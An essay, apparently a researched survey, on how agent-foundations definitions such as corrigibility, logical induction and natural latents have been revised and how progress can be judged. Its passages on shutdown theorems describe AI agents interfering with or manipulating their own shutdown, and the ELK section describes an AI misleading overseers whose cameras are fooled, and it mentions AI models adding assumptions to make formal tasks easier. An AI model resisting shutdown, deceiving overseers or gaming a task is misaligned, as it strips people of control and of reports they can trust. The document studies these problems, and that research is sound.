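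The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check this. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that a successful check doesn't show that an informal proof was correct, because an AI can change the proof's meaning while translating it. This concern hardly applies to Lorell's theorem, since he published no informal proof. But the definitions and the statement could still have been wrong, and one reader had seen AI models add assumptions to make their task easier.

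Before Lorell's announcement, the reader had written his own formal version of the conjecture without AI. A short addition to Lorell's files proved that version too, so both statements could be wrong in the same way only if two people had independently made the same mistake. The reader also ran the result through a stricter checker designed to catch attempts to cheat.

Lorell said he hadn't studied the proof's internals carefully, and when someone asked why the problem was so hard, he had no idea. Lakatos thought much of a proof's value came from the concepts it produced, such as the simple polyhedron, and so far this proof has produced none. The invalid proof of 2025 had at least suggested a reason for the theorem, which was that values that give similar predictions can be merged. Lorell wants a proof that people can follow, preferably one that constructs the deterministic latent. He also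 wants a smaller constant, because he expects a nearly tight bound to reveal more about the problem. He thinks a proof that gives a constant of 500 when the true value is 2 probably works by some irrelevant route.

### Whether the definition is worth having

The theorem establishes that two definitions roughly agree, but not that either describes the concepts people use. Even the contributor who proposed the stronger version didn't think the problem was particularly important to the wider research programme.

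In 2023 Soares, who had worked on corrigibility and decision theory, reviewed Wentworth's earlier theory of natural abstractions. He shared Wentworth's hope that an AI would use concepts such as "tree" and "window" for the same reason it would use the energy of a gas. Anyone who can't simulate the whole gas, whether a physicist or a superintelligence, can best predict one particle's velocity after a long time by using the gas's energy. But Soares thought the mathematics achieved much less than Wentworth claimed.

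One of his objections was that a central theorem applied only to infinitely many variables and gave no useful approximation for finite numbers, although there are only finitely many windows. Natural latents largely answer this objection. *Natural Latents: The Math* presents handling approximation as a major, previously missing piece, and the later theorems work with as few as two variables and have explicit error bounds.

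Soares also objected that another theorem assumed what most needed explaining, namely that a small summary captures everything relevant in an observation, as a thermometer reading does for a gas. He wanted to know why such summaries are so common and how to find them. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. Natural latents don't fill it, because the redundancy condition also assumes that each observation contains such a summary.

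Wentworth and Lorell reply mainly with empirical evidence. Babies learn words from a few examples, so they must already have most of the concepts. Different neural networks also develop similar internal representations, some of which people can interpret. This is good evidence that minds often share concepts, but it doesn't show that the shared concepts are natural latents. Soares suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used.

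## Whether the revisions converged

Most of the revisions in these seven histories were reasonable at the time, but that doesn't show that they converged. The table lists the counterexample that changed each definition most. Lakatos used "surrender" to mean giving up a conjecture and starting again.

| Definition | Decisive counterexample | Kind | Repair in Lakatos's terms | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
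| Corrigibility through utility indifference | Machinery without a halt command | Impossibility proof, if the desiderata are read strictly | Surrender | Stable indifference remains unsolved |
| Corrigibility through uncertainty about human wishes | A sign error in the robot's reward | Offended intuition | Surrender | One of several rival definitions |
| Coherent probabilities for sentences | No program can calculate them | Impossibility proof | None fits: a new criterion replaced the old one | Logical induction meets most desiderata but is too slow to use |
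| Choosing each action separately | Two copies that must differ | Refuted claim | Lemma-incorporation | Choosing whole policies works but costs too much computation |
| Counterfactuals from proofs | The five-and-ten problem | Offended intuition | Exception-barring, by the chicken rule | No agreed definition |
| Trust as proof of a successor's soundness | The Löbian obstacle | Impossibility proof | Lemma-incorporation, after a move to expected utility | Theorems with strong assumptions |
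| Natural latents, in two versions | Rare outcomes that broke the 2025 proof | Refuted step in a proof | A new proof of the same conjecture | The versions agree up to a constant factor |

Some of these labels are debatable. For instance, if utility indifference was supposed to satisfy all five desiderata, the machinery refutes that claim. Still, two of the definitions had decisive counterexamples that only conflicted with an intuition, and neither has an agreed successor. The off-switch theorem is true, and the agent that takes the five makes no mistake in its proofs, so researchers had no faulty step to repair.

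### Four tests

Convergence can mean several things. Four of them are possible to check:

1. The later definition implies the earlier desiderata, apart from any that someone has proved incompatible with the rest.
2. Separate lines of work reach the same object.
3. The definition yields results that nobody designed it to yield.
4. New counterexamples do less damage than old ones.

Logical induction does well at preserving earlier desiderata. It implies coherence in the limit and sensible guesses about unpredictable digits, and it lacks only Gaifman's property, which no computable process of this kind can have. Choosing whole policies preserves Dai's original aim of finding the best overall strategy. Deterministic natural latents also meet the older stochastic conditions, because

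I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ H(Λ | X₁).

In words, X₂ can't reveal more about the latent than X₁ leaves unknown. The 2026 theorem supplies a rough converse.

The work on self-trust only partly passes. Its theorems no longer require proof of a successor's soundness, but they come close to violating the principle that an agent needn't predict its successor's choices. The work on counterfactuals has produced no later definition to test.

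The desiderata for corrigibility keep changing. Hudson claims to satisfy four of the five from 2015 and adds an extension for successors. By Hudson's account, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt added others in 2023, including that the agent must keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown and that shutting down must not cause harm. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, requires less. His agent must accept shutdown only when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and it may encourage people to shut it down. An agent that gets its own shutdown button pressed could therefore satisfy Thorstad's list while violating the 2015 list.

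No case clearly shows separate lines of work reaching the same concept. This happened with computation in 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave very different definitions that turned out to cover the same functions. Logical induction joined two lines of work, but the same few people had pursued both. Lakatos, in a passage Corfield quotes, described a related check. After a proof produces a new concept, mathematicians look for it in the proofs of other theorems and treat it as basic if it keeps turning up.

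Natural latents and condensation are better candidates for convergence. *Condensation and relevance* describes their common aim, which is to show that if two agents agree on a few observable things, such as the readings of scientific instruments, then under further assumptions they should also share many abstract concepts. A common aim is much weaker evidence of convergence than a proof that both theories pick out the same concepts would be.

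Corrigibility and self-trust also overlap, since the definition of trust that Demski and his coauthors use can apply to an AI's trust in people. An AI that trusted people in this sense would not want to manipulate those who control its shutdown button. But the definition doesn't require the AI to shut down when they press the button, so it covers only part of the 2015 list.

Logical induction is also the clearest case of a definition with results that nobody planned, since ten desiderata followed from two. Policy choice also had an unplanned result. Dai introduced it so that an agent could coordinate with itself, and fifteen years later Demski and his coauthors showed that in a fair world an agent that chooses policies never strictly prefers to modify itself. The corrigibility definitions mostly produce the behavior that their designers built into them. For example, Nayebi's agent waits for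 permission because its designers reward waiting.

Counterexamples to logical induction have become less damaging. The one that used blocks of sentences about the same digit weakened a theorem about calibration but did not change the criterion. For natural latents, a 2024 counterexample showed that nearly equal predictions need not give nearly equivalent latents, one in 2025 invalidated a proof, and one in 2026 refuted only a stronger version of a theorem. The 2024 counterexample still stands, however. In the work on self-trust, the Löbian obstacle made an agent's theory inconsistent, whereas *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if one assumption fails by a small amount, the conclusion weakens by at most that amount.

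Policy choice passes this test too easily, because an agent that by definition chooses the policy with the highest expected utility can't choose one it estimates to be worse. This is a little like defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies Euler's formula. The difficulty is now in making the estimates, which the agent that planned to dance got wrong.

For counterfactuals, the later counterexample was worse than the earlier one. The chicken rule was the repair for the five-and-ten problem, but in Troll Bridge it causes the agent to fail.

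Corrigibility proposals also still face serious new objections. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between long and short runs. Thorstad considers a game that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Suppose the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 101. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 101. The trained agent chooses each length half the time and averages 51, and this loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins. The trained agent still gets the highest possible usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

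### Precise desiderata and conflicting ones

Logical induction passes every test except agreement between separate lines of work, while the work on counterfactuals passes none. The difference between logical induction and corrigibility is the easiest to explain. Researchers on logical uncertainty could state most of their requirements mathematically. Sawin and Demski proved that some of these requirements conflicted, so others knew which combination to stop looking for. They could give up Gaifman's property without losing what they mainly wanted, and they could judge each new proposal against much the same list of requirements.

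The corrigibility desiderata also conflict, but how badly depends on the meaning of "otherwise" in the fifth desideratum, which nobody has settled. Each researcher reads the word differently and so works on a slightly different problem. For instance, we learn little about Nayebi's ranked goals from a fault in Thornley's incomplete preferences.

Precision doesn't remove such a conflict, but it makes the choices clearer. Nayebi responds to an impossibility theorem by giving up the single reward, but the theorem doesn't show that this is the right thing to give up. Hudson gives up the discounting instead, and someone else might settle for fewer environments. Each item on the list is something people want the machine to do, so dropping any of them is a loss.

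### Going in circles or finding a constraint

The same obstacles keep returning, and a sceptic could say that the field is going in circles. Because of Löb's theorem, one agent cannot trust a successor by proof, another takes $5 instead of $10, and a third does not cross a safe bridge. Trouble with self-coordination appears in Dai's 2010 game, in the 2017 formulas for functional decision theory, and in the 2025 theorem on self-trust, which has to assume it is absent. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable*, a paper on how AI agents treat human override, still described stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem, eleven years after Soares and colleagues wrote about it.

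But repeated failure can also reflect a real constraint, as it did for inventors of perpetual motion machines, who failed because of a law of physics. An obstacle is more likely to be a real constraint if it persists when the assumptions change and if a proof identifies the premises it depends on. Löb's theorem meets both conditions. It applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic, and every way around it requires giving up something specific. Agents can use weaker theories, settle for consistency instead of soundness, or replace proof with probability.

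The 2017 formulas and the 2015 correction term are better evidence for the sceptic. The formulas repeated a fault that Dai had already fixed, and the correction term failed on a problem that a reader of Armstrong's blog had already raised. In both cases the constraint was real, but researchers didn't keep track of what they had learned about it.

The shutdown theorems are harder to judge. Soares and colleagues started from utility functions, Thornley from preferences that needn't fit a utility function, and Nayebi from rewards in environments the agent only partly observes. All three found that ordinary goals give an agent reasons to interfere with its own shutdown or neglect it.

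Thorstad accepts Thornley's First Theorem for the sake of argument but doubts that it describes the situation people worry about. The agent in the theorem would rather keep running, and nobody has asked it to stop. Suppose it expects 10 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. A request to stop is a warning, and might raise its probability of a catastrophe worth −1,000 from almost nothing to 2 percent. Carrying on is then worth

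0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2,

so the agent would rather stop. An agent that cares about human wishes may also dislike defying a request. It would then violate Thornley's premise that the agent doesn't mind, in itself, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

Both replies work only if the agent cares about roughly what people care about. Carey's robot with the sign error would ignore the request. Thorstad concedes that an agent could badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, but thinks people who rely on the theorems must argue that such agents are likely.

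*The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents usually treat their goals as settled and so wouldn't take a request as evidence about what to want. It also gives Paul Christiano's rival view that training an AI to defer may make corrigibility stable. The theorems don't show which view is right, because that depends on what training produces.

An obstacle can also mean that a concept isn't worth defining. In a passage that Corfield quotes, one of Lakatos's pupils wants to find the exact boundary between polyhedra that satisfy Euler's formula and those that don't. Another pupil, Zeta, replies that the boundary may be an accident of no interest, and that a rational person should be prepared to replace the problem. The boundary turned out to be worth finding, as Corfield grants, but nobody has yet found anything comparable for the five desiderata of corrigibility.

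### Definitions that nobody wrote up

All of this evidence comes from definitions that someone thought worth describing. Garrabrant's first proposal for logical uncertainty is known mainly because he and Demski later described it. Demski discarded several drafts of his work on communication between agents. After Lorell announced the proof about natural latents, two readers mentioned that they had tried and failed to get AI models to prove the same result, one of them after weeks of work. They might never have mentioned these attempts if Lorell had failed too.

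The field is fairly open about published mistakes. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now opens with a notice of an invalid step and a new proof. Readers know about that failure because the original claim was public, but there is no such record of a definition that its inventor abandoned after an afternoon.

Failures missing from the record make success look more common than it is. Suppose researchers tried twenty definitions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of yielding important results nobody had planned. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. One success like logical induction is therefore weak evidence about the next proposal unless we know how many others failed.

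Selection can also make the field look worse. Histories of counterexamples leave out definitions that nobody attacked successfully, and a story about a troll under a bridge is easier to remember than a definition that caused no trouble. Counterexamples may become less damaging simply because fewer people are looking for them.

### Computers that play the game

The procedure can be studied more directly by running it many times. Alison Pease built a computer model of Lakatos's classroom for her 2007 doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh. Each student was a copy of a program that invents concepts and conjectures, and another program served as the teacher. The students compared examples and could give up a conjecture, exclude its exceptions or dispute a definition. For instance, the claim that every whole number has an even number of divisors fails for 1, 4, 9 and 16. A program that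 has the concept of a square can restrict the claim to numbers that aren't squares, which makes it true. Pease showed that a program can make some of Lakatos's repairs, at least where the concepts are already exact.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tried something similar with language models and everyday concepts. They chose ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "game" and "to lie", and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. One copy of a model then described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. The instructions forbade merely listing exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds (1,200 cycles in total). In a longer experiment, three weaker or older models from different companies took turns at random for fifty rounds (6,000 cycles).

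The two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 of the counterexamples from Opus 4.5. On average they accepted 32 percent, while Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, accepted 60 percent. Of the 300 human judgements, 108 differed from the model's, and in 96 of those the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. On average, a person rejected slightly more than half of the cases the model accepted. One case the model accepted was children's make-believe without fixed rules, offered as a game that a definition had left out. Four of the five people said it wasn't a game.

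People also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of human judges scored between 0.10 and 0.38. The model scored 0.42 against the majority human view. Some cases were clear. For example, everyone accepted a professional poker player who isn't enjoying a game as a counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun".

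Many rounds of revision made the definitions longer without making them better. Their average length grew from 11 words to 95 in fifty rounds. On a five-point scale, the model's ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7, while its ratings for accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The share of counterexamples that the model judged valid fell from 48 percent to 9 percent. Showing the models all the earlier rounds didn't help. The models also repeatedly added and removed some conditions. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

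The experiment is a reason for caution in judging convergence by whether new counterexamples do less damage. Good counterexamples became rare while accuracy stayed level, because the critic had become worse at finding the definition's faults, not because the definition had improved.

Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play under the same conditions, and much stronger models have come out since. Their experiment also differs from agent foundations because everyday concepts come without proofs. A counterexample can't expose a faulty lemma, so the natural response is to add another clause to the definition. Language models can do better where the claims are exact, as Claude Opus 5 did with the stronger claim about natural latents. *CRAFT*, a 2026 method for checking mathematical claims with AI, also looks for counterexamples first, because models can give confident explanations of false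 statements.

### Where new definitions come from

Players of the Counterexample Game can only revise the wording of a definition. Corfield (2002), in *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process*, objects that Lakatos's method explains this kind of change but not more fundamental ones. Mathematicians also argue about whether a definition has the right level of generality, whether one theory gives simpler proofs than another, and whether a line of research has been disappointing. A counterexample rarely settles such questions. Corfield also rejects Lakatos's view that creative work ends once a theory has axioms. He thinks axioms support a more refined kind of informal thought, in which mathematicians can still disagree about a great deal.

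Lakatos credited Philipp Seidel with discovering the method in the 1840s, when Seidel examined a faulty proof by Cauchy and arrived at the concept of uniform convergence. In his later essay, Corfield asks what we should then make of all earlier mathematics. Mormann (2002), in *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics*, draws a broader view from Lakatos, in which the main driver of conceptual change is the variation of concepts through their axioms, which needn't begin with a refutation.

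Logical induction fits Mormann's description better than Lakatos's. Garrabrant and colleagues kept Ramsey and de Finetti's ban on exploitation but changed which bettors it covered. They had learned from earlier counterexamples what a good definition must handle, but they arrived at theirs by noticing that two requirements were special cases of a single one. The work on self-trust changed direction when Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilities, although this observation didn't refute anything. The flaw that Gillen and Harwood found in the work on natural latents led to a new proof but changed neither definition. Dai's game is the clearest case of a refutation that produced a new definition, because asking why the two copies failed led almost directly to the idea of choosing whole policies.

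## How progress can be judged before a field agrees on its concepts

New work is easier to judge when everyone in a field agrees on an example of good work. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called such an example a paradigm. Newton's *Principia* was one, because later physicists copied both its laws and its way of solving problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm in this sense suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and provides the standard for judging a proposed solution. Kuhn measured the progress of a mature science by the puzzles it solves.

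In what Kuhn called a "pre-paradigm" science, rival schools have different theories, methods and even assumptions about what exists. They achieve little together because they keep arguing about fundamentals. The field has no shared standard for judging whether it is advancing, because each school has its own. Defenders and critics of functional decision theory, for example, disagree about the Bomb case because they judge a theory by different standards, so either side can announce an advance that the other won't recognize. In Kuhn's account, this ends when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that members of the others join it.

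Logical induction is the closest thing to a paradigm in agent foundations. It raised new puzzles, such as how an agent should act on the market's prices, and its imaginary traders gave researchers a method of proof. But corrigibility researchers don't judge their definitions against it. Calling the field pre-paradigmatic suggests that a paradigm is coming. Kuhn took most of his examples from fields that eventually got one, so they don't help much in recognizing a field that never will.

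### Novel facts and good explications

Lakatos later proposed a way to judge empirical science that doesn't require everyone to agree on a paradigm. He assessed research programmes, each of which is a series of theories with a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Lakatos, a programme is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that nobody would otherwise have expected, and some of the predictions come true. For example, Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. A programme is degenerating, as Lakatos thought Marxism was, if it predicts nothing new, or if its predictions keep failing and its supporters explain the failures afterwards.

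In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of agent foundations might be the belief that ideal agency has an exact mathematical description. The chicken rule looks like an adjustment to the protective belt, because it was meant to remove a known failure. The ten properties that followed unexpectedly from logical induction look like progress, but they are theorems, which follow from their definitions whatever the world is like, so they aren't novel facts in Lakatos's sense. A surprising and correct prediction about people or machines would count as a novel fact.

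Lakatos also set no deadline for a research programme to make progress. He thought Niels Bohr had been rational to keep working on a model of the atom whose foundations were inconsistent, and that a degenerating programme could recover. Supporters of a programme can therefore always ask for more time.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered criteria for judging a definition directly. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. A good replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, and fruitful, meaning that it supports many general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as those requirements allow. Temperature, for example, replaced the everyday notion of warmth. The two don't always match. On a frosty day, a metal rail feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Physicists accept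 the mismatch because the laws of heat are stated in terms of temperature.

Carnap was willing to give up much of a definition's similarity to the original concept to make it more fruitful. For corrigibility, that could be a bad trade. A reader of Altair's essay *Agent foundations* remarked that an empty Python terminal is in a sense already a corrigible AI, because it does whatever one types into it. "Does what it is told" is a simple definition that one could make exact, but people wanted the concept for machines capable enough to resist correction.

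The criteria also have no agreed weights. Carnap's own account of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis was exact and yielded many theorems, but it gave every universal law a probability of zero in an infinite universe, no matter how many instances had been checked. Carnap answered that confidence in the next instance is what matters in practice. Someone who values similarity will treat the zero probability as a refutation, though it may be acceptable to someone who values fruitfulness.

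### Confusion, uptake and use

Researchers in the field often describe their aim as becoming less confused. *Deconfusion*, a short account of this aim, explains that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but are still too confused to define them. By this measure, the work succeeds when a puzzling question gets a clear answer or turns out to be badly posed. Understanding the Löbian obstacle was progress of this kind, because it led researchers to stop asking how an agent could prove its own theory sound and ask what it could rely on instead.

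Reduced confusion is hard to verify because confusion is private. Wentworth once announced that a model of agents had resolved all of his most pressing confusions about what sort of thing human values are. A critic of Altair's essay cites this as a warning, because many readers had explained at length why they thought the model conflicted with the facts. Learning more can also make people feel more confused, as Dai's list of open problems suggests. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a sceptical essay that its author is still revising, says that no progress in the field makes anyone feel closer to its goal. The lack of that feeling isn't strong evidence either. One could test for reduced confusion publicly by giving several people the same problems before and after a new theory appears and checking whether their answers agree more often, though agreement might rise only because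 those who disagreed had left.

Uptake by outsiders is harder to fake. If people with no stake in a concept used it to solve their own problems, that would be good evidence of progress. But outsiders may take up a theory in order to reject it, as Schwarz did when he refereed the paper on functional decision theory. They may also not know about it. Mercier and colleagues asked for something much like logical induction without citing it.

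The most demanding measure of progress is whether developers use a theory to build or test AI systems. Resolution, a non-profit that began work on alignment theory in June 2026, said at its launch that no existing non-profit working on such theory had yet affected how developers train the largest models. Lack of use is weak evidence against a young theory, since mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them in cryptography. Use can also make a theory look better than it is, because engineers tend to adopt whatever is easy to measure. Something easy to measure can miss what matters, as with the usefulness score for agents that have no preference between short and long runs.

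### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

Altair's essay and the discussion beneath it are largely a dispute about which of these measures apply. Mathematicians need not care whether their theorems describe anything real, while scientists look for theories that fit what they observe. Altair wants to prove theorems about a real event that hasn't happened yet, the arrival of powerful agents. He can't experiment on such agents, and he thinks building them to do so would be fatal. He also doesn't think today's AI models display what he is trying to understand.

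He thinks the field has enough data but lacks understanding. Nobody could have worked out chemistry from everyday experience, because too many theories of matter would have fitted it. But he thinks decades of living among agents, and many discussions with other researchers, provide enough observations for a theory of agency. Being asked what experiments he plans feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

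The longest reply, longer than the essay itself, came from a self-described outsider to AI safety. The commenter argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. The commenter also thought that Altair does lack important data about how far people and AI models behave like agents. People seem to resemble ideal agents in some respects and not in others, and a theory of agency ought to identify which. If the theory explains nothing about people or existing AI, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful machines.

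Another reader defended thinking from first principles by listing successes such as Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. This reader added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few successes of this size could justify many failures. The critic answered that such ideas became good science only because people tested the early versions and threw out the bad ones. On this view, a failed experiment is useful because it rules something out, and someone who can't imagine a relevant experiment can't discover that a theory is about the wrong thing.

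Altair then narrowed his claim. He wrote that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he would look for ways to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. He didn't have one yet, so there was nothing to check. He had been working on the problem for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This answers the charge that he doesn't care about evidence, but it doesn't give anyone a way to tell whether he is making slow progress or no progress.

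Another critic compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter experiments can't reach. Altair objected that he wants a general theory of agency that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The critic asked for an example of such a prediction. A different reader offered his own prediction about Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable pattern and favours the simple ones. He had expected language models to approximate it reasonably well without extra training, and apparently they do. He conceded that this was only loosely connected with agent foundations. Lakatos would count it as a novel prediction if rival views didn't make it, although "reasonably well" is imprecise.

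The discussion also weakened Altair's favourite precedent. He had presented Turing as someone trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. A reader pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper was an attempt to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair still held his account, though he wasn't very confident of it. Hilbert had asked for a procedure that decides whether any given statement of logic is provable. Turing therefore had a precisely stated problem and could tell when he had solved it, whereas researchers in agent foundations are still looking for such a problem.

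Readers disagreed about whether a paradigm is forming. One argued in a response essay that the field is creating a paradigm, and proposed "outcome influencing systems" as the concept its researchers have been looking for. Another thought it was a mistake to wait for a single theory of agents, and said that the study of thinking already exists, includes the work of Gödel, Darwin and Chomsky, and will keep developing new branches. Altair himself wrote that agent foundations isn't a cohesive field yet.

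### What a funder found in 2016

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to judge MIRI's progress by asking qualified people to read its work. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about computer systems that reason about systems like themselves.

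Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four results that existed as papers or drafts. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, on Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

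Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a proof system that reasons about itself. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers judged the overall output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They generally doubted that solving the field's problems was crucial for safety, and there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own verdict.

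MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 90 percent of the time when there has been no progress and 80 percent of the time when there has. Learning that they were unimpressed should then lower a 50 percent estimate of the probability of progress only to 0.8/1.7, or about 47 percent. But any group can say this about its critics. If MIRI's prediction was sound, judging its progress required a better test, and Open Philanthropy reported that it hadn't seen a compelling one.

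Timing also affected the review, because the papers included *Inductive Coherence*, an intermediate step that logical induction soon replaced. Logical induction was the fifth result, but it was unpublished and MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* reports that a leading machine-learning researcher later reviewed it very positively. The funder then granted $3.75 million over three years, largely for two reasons: that review, and less worry that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement now that it had made more grants in the area. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further $2,652,500 over two years. The verdict depends heavily on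 who is asked when so few people are qualified to judge, and here one review helped to raise annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million.

### MIRI's verdicts on its own work

MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and turned mainly to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this engineering-heavy push had "largely failed". The agent foundations team continued at about the same size. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported little progress anywhere, including at MIRI, compared with what aligning a superintelligence would require. It made policy and public communication its priorities, hoping for an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about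 such agreements.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but had grown increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results soon enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and asked readers to support his work directly. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, someone helping to find the team a new home reported that an application on behalf of several former members had raised only small amounts of money.

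Not everyone at MIRI dismissed the research. One person there explained in the same comments that the leadership no longer had enough hope in it to fund it, but that he thought its existence was a net benefit. A reader found the decision to stop funding it odd, since the point of a pause in AI development would be to allow time for research like this. In a 2025 fundraising discussion, a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

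These judgements are compatible, because a definition can improve every year and still come too late to affect the machines people build. MIRI's leaders were mainly judging whether the work would be finished in time, which depends on the speed of AI development as much as on the quality of the definitions.

In 2026 several of the same people came together again on a new team at Resolution. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the members as himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They are working on concepts (building on condensation), trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen thinks this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

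Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July and quotes the funder's chief executive, who called it the funder's biggest technical safety grant so far. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). In 2016 the funder declined to pay $1.5 million a year for MIRI's work, and it now supports Resolution, which employs five people to continue that work. But the grant also covers other research, including learning theory and methods of supervising AI, so it can't be read as a judgement on agent foundations.

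The number of theorems proved from a definition will be a poor measure of its value if proofs become cheap to produce. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how AI agents at the new organisation, Resolution, took about a week to translate a difficult body of mathematics for learning theory into some 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000. The proof about natural latents also suggests that proofs may become this cheap. Resolution's founders remark that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions.

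Cryptographers judge definitions differently. RESI, an institute founded by Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai to work on safe superintelligence, models its work on theirs. A definition of security specifies what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. Researchers then look for a scheme that provably resists such attacks under stated assumptions, and if they prove that no scheme can, they revise the definition. RESI expects definitions and constructions to develop together in the same way. The test doesn't require a paradigm, since anyone can check whether something satisfies a definition. Logical induction passes, and the five desiderata for corrigibility fail if read strictly. However, a Python terminal might also pass, and the test can't show that a definition is about the right thing.

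### Looking for failures before formalizing

Christiano, one of the advisers in the 2016 review, prefers to work in a different order. In *My research methodology* (2021), he described alternating between proposing a way to train an AI and trying to think of a plausible story in which that method produces a machine that deliberately works against people. The story doesn't have to be likely, but it has to be consistent with what we know. If he finds one, he changes the proposal or gives it up. He leaves most of a proposal's details vague until it has survived this test.

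Later that year, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, presented the method as a game between a builder and a breaker. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could replace the diamond with a picture that fools the cameras. The AI might know about the swap even though a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong. The builder suggests training the AI to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" on cases where people know the right answer.

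The breaker replies that the AI might learn to predict what a person watching the screen would say. Such an AI would answer correctly throughout training but wrongly when the cameras are fooled. The builder could respond by penalizing complicated solutions, hoping that reporting what the AI knows is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker then supposes that the AI represents the world so differently from us that translating its knowledge takes more code than imitating us, so the builder has to find another approach.

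Christiano would count a proposal as progress if nobody could tell a plausible story of how it fails. A story that defeats a whole class of proposals is also useful, because it saves people from trying the rest of the class. The method is well suited to a field without settled concepts, because the players only have to agree that the diamond is gone and the AI has answered that it is still there. They can do that without agreeing on a definition of honesty or corrigibility. The method might also have saved work on utility indifference, since a breaker needs no theorems to think of an agent that builds an arm to press its own button.

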